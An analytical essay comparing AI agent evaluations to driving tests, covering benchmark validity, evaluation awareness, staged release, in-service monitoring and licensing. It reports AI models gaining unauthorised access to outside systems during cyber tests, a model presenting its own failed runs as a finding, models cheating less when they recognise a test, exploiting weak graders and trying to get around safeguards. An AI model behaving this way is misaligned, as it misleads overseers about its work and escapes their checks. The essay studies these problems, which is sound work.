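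For the previous models, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low, citing disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents, in which models whose instructions described a simulation had been connected to the internet by mistake and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

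Anthropic made the release decision itself, with some outside evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR worked without pay. Anthropic was able to review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model. The model tested may therefore have differed from the one released, whereas a driving examiner tests the same person who receives the licence.

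Before OpenAI's staff may use a model like GPT-6 Astra, the model must pass what the company calls a "blocking alignment evaluation", which resembles a compulsory component of a driving test. The check comes before the first real use, which for an AI company is usually internal.

### Which tasks to test

The designers of Ohio's virtual driving test could start from crash records. Designers of agent tests have no comparable records of what goes wrong at work, so they choose tasks on other grounds. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 areas where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and finance. It leaves out government and real estate.

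If 206 tasks were spread evenly, each area would have about 19. An agent that passed all 19 could still fail up to about 15% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Testing tools separately also misses failures that occur when agents combine them. An agent that handles email and payments well may still go wrong when an email contains a payment instruction. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, so testing each pair three times takes 570 tests, and these would cover only one mock company and one kind of user.

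Some tests now start from real failures, as Ohio's did. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built such a test, according to Fast Company Middle East. It checks whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what its user asked for. Choosing scenarios this way is sensible, but each incident is a single case that someone noticed and reported, and nobody knows what share of all the harm from agents it represents.

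A developer can make an agent easier to test by seeking approval for fewer tasks. An agent approved only to pay invoices under £500 to suppliers already on file has something like the operational design domain of a driverless car, and testers could examine that job thoroughly. But the approval would mean little if the same agent could also follow a request to renegotiate a supplier's contract. Software would have to restrict the agent to the approved job, and users would lose the flexibility for which they chose a general-purpose agent.

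### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI's index combines models' results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, despite their similar index scores. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

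*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's work by the percentage of rubric items it satisfies, and a model needs 100% before Epoch would hand over the task. The paper also describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic grader that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed Astra's work.

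Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks mislead. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty relative to earlier AI systems instead of people, prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and cannot stop developers from training models for the test.

The 17-point gap comes from one small employer with its own house style. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the earlier round had 11 tasks. If the November round had about as many, three tasks on which Fable scored about 60 points higher would account for the entire gap. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, even though they consider it bad at software engineering. Both rankings may be right for the work they cover, which would make it hard to certify an agent for work in general with a single score.

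The index can still be useful despite the gap. It may separate this year's models from those of two years ago even if it can't separate two of the best. Similarly, simulator scores tend to agree less with road results among healthy drivers, who differ little in ability. But a certifier mostly has to decide about new models, which are likely to be similar in ability.

Other comparisons also find that AI systems can score well on tests and still produce unusable work. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by now an old model, work on real software issues. Its code passed the project maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time (confidence interval 19% to 57%). Researchers reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found none that the project could have accepted without changes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in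 which human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered.

| Test | What counts as success | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORGWorld | Completing a simulated workday within the rules | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.6% |
| Epoch AI's own work, November 2026 | Share of rubric items met | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a professional's | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
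| METR, automated tests | Code passes the maintainers' tests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% |
| METR, review by hand | Code is ready to use as it stands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None of those reviewed |

Most rows differ in both the model and the work, so only METR's pair isolates the effect of the standard. The low figures are also rising fast. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects, about a sixth of Fable 5's rate.

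Epoch has also shown how a test on real work can support a narrow approval. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. Epoch tested the same job that it then handed over, so it had to extrapolate almost nothing, and someone there can still spot a bad chart.

These studies all compare one kind of test with a more demanding one, so they are evidence of concurrent validity. None of them tracks agents after deployment to count errors such as wrong payments or deleted files. An equivalent for agents of the Ohio study, which linked simulated drives to crashes in the following year, would have to do that.

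### Models that recognise a test

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. It distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A model could be highly aware and still invariant, in which case its test results would be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. Anthropic asks for this kind of consistency in its published principles for Claude.

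Some models write that a situation looks like a test, so researchers can look for test awareness in a model's output. This misses awareness that does not appear in the text. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit of its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a concrete choice.

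| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness lowers its confidence in the model's safety. In the post, cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. The 43% could include cases in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test, and cases in which it took a risk because the danger looked fake. The two kinds of cases would require opposite corrections to the audit results.

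Testers can measure the effect directly by running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment using a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

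The post stresses that this result is tentative, because it comes from a few days' work and one added line in one task. A second observation supports it. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models on a set of honeypots, but it exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. It also seemed to overclaim and take advantage of weak graders about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The honeypot results alone would therefore have overstated the improvement.

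A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model recognises a share a of its tasks as tests, its overall rate of cheating is

a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

If the model cheats in 7% of the tasks it believes are tests and 34% of those it believes are real, its overall rates depend on how well it tells them apart. With invented shares, a model that recognises 90% of test tasks and mistakes 10% of real ones for tests would cheat in 9.7% of test tasks and 31.3% of real ones. Running ten times as many tests would give a more precise estimate of the 9.7%, but would not reveal the higher rate in real tasks.

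People also behave differently when they are tested, and the Swedish drivers with visual field loss may have tried harder because their licences were at stake. But everyone who takes a road test knows it is a test, so a licensing authority that follows drivers afterwards can learn how much a pass typically overstates their ability. With AI models, the size of the effect can change sharply between versions, as it apparently did between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so a correction worked out for one version may be wrong for the next one a few weeks later.

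A test of ability can also become invalid if the model recognises it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which an earlier model recognised the web-search test it was taking and obtained the answers. The scores in those cases do not measure how well the model searches the web.

Other developers have the same difficulty. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discusses how evaluation awareness limits its alignment tests. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fast Company Middle East that models naturally reveal less about their work in plain language as they become more capable. If he is right, developers will become less able to tell from what a model writes whether it suspects a test.

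### Testing with real work and watching after release

Testers can respond by making the mock workplace more convincing, with old emails, inconsistent records and hours of dull work before anything suspicious happens. This also improves the test in other ways, because real offices have muddled records. A model may still recognise the test, and testers would need an experiment like peralice's to find out whether it does. Under a credibility assessment like the one in the UN rules for driverless vehicles, the developer would also compare the agent's behaviour in the mock company with its behaviour in a real one.

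Developers can also build tests from real usage. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated deployment based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around an automatic safeguard in Codex, compared with a rate of 5% for Sol.

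Tasks like these contain fewer signs that the company is invented, and their mix reflects what people ask for. But OpenAI's engineers are an unusual group of users, and results from their coding tasks may not carry over to an agent that manages a dentist's calendar. People also chose those tasks with the abilities of earlier models in mind, and they will give a better model harder and riskier work. The comparison with Sol, a form of relative validity, is good evidence that Astra behaves better on such tasks, but half as many alerts could still be too many.

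Staged release limits harm while evidence from real use builds up. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group and kept testing it with partners before releasing it more widely. Anthropic instead uses an application process for Mythos, which selects trustworthy users rather than easy tasks. This protects against misuse much better than against an agent's own mistakes, which might harm a vetted hospital laboratory as easily as anyone else. Singapore, by contrast, allowed driverless vehicles onto harder roads only after they had shown they could handle them.

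In-service monitoring covers tasks that testers did not anticipate. OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which takes considerable computing power. The monitoring can stop activity that looks unauthorised, but OpenAI admits that it can also pause legitimate work.

The rarer harmful actions are, the larger the share of a monitor's interruptions that fall on harmless tasks. Suppose that 10 in a million tasks involve a harmful action, and that the monitor stops 8 of those but also one in every thousand harmless tasks. It would interrupt about 1,000 harmless tasks to stop the 8 harmful ones. A company might accept that for bank transfers, where a pause delays the transfer by a few minutes, but switch the monitor off for drafting emails.

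An agent may do millions of tasks in a week, so monitoring also provides the data on later outcomes that driving researchers struggled to collect. A developer could use its test results to predict how often the monitor will stop an agent, then check the prediction within days. This check would miss any harm the monitor doesn't detect, so someone would have to review a random sample of unflagged tasks by hand.

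### Licences for agents and for their makers

Some proposals would turn simulated deployment tests into a formal licence, as Pfotenhauer and colleagues suggest for autonomous systems in general. But a manager who hears that an office agent has "passed its test" may stop checking its payments, even though the test covered only one mock company and perhaps an earlier version of the software.

A licence could instead apply to the developer. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Critics objected that large companies could bear the cost far more easily than small ones or volunteers who build open models. Like the safety management audits in the UN vehicle rules, this kind of licence would depend less on any single exam and more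 on how the company works.

Professional licensing offers a third model. A newly qualified doctor has passed exams and treated patients under supervision, may practise only within a certain field, and can lose their licence. An agent could likewise start with a human approving every payment and earn more freedom in that one job. Koopman's objection to driving tests for cars applies here too, since an examiner who passes a young doctor assumes a general good sense that nobody has shown an agent to have. Withdrawing one doctor's licence also leaves other doctors at work, whereas all copies of an agent share its faults, so a regulator might have to simultaneously stop invoice payments at every company that uses it.
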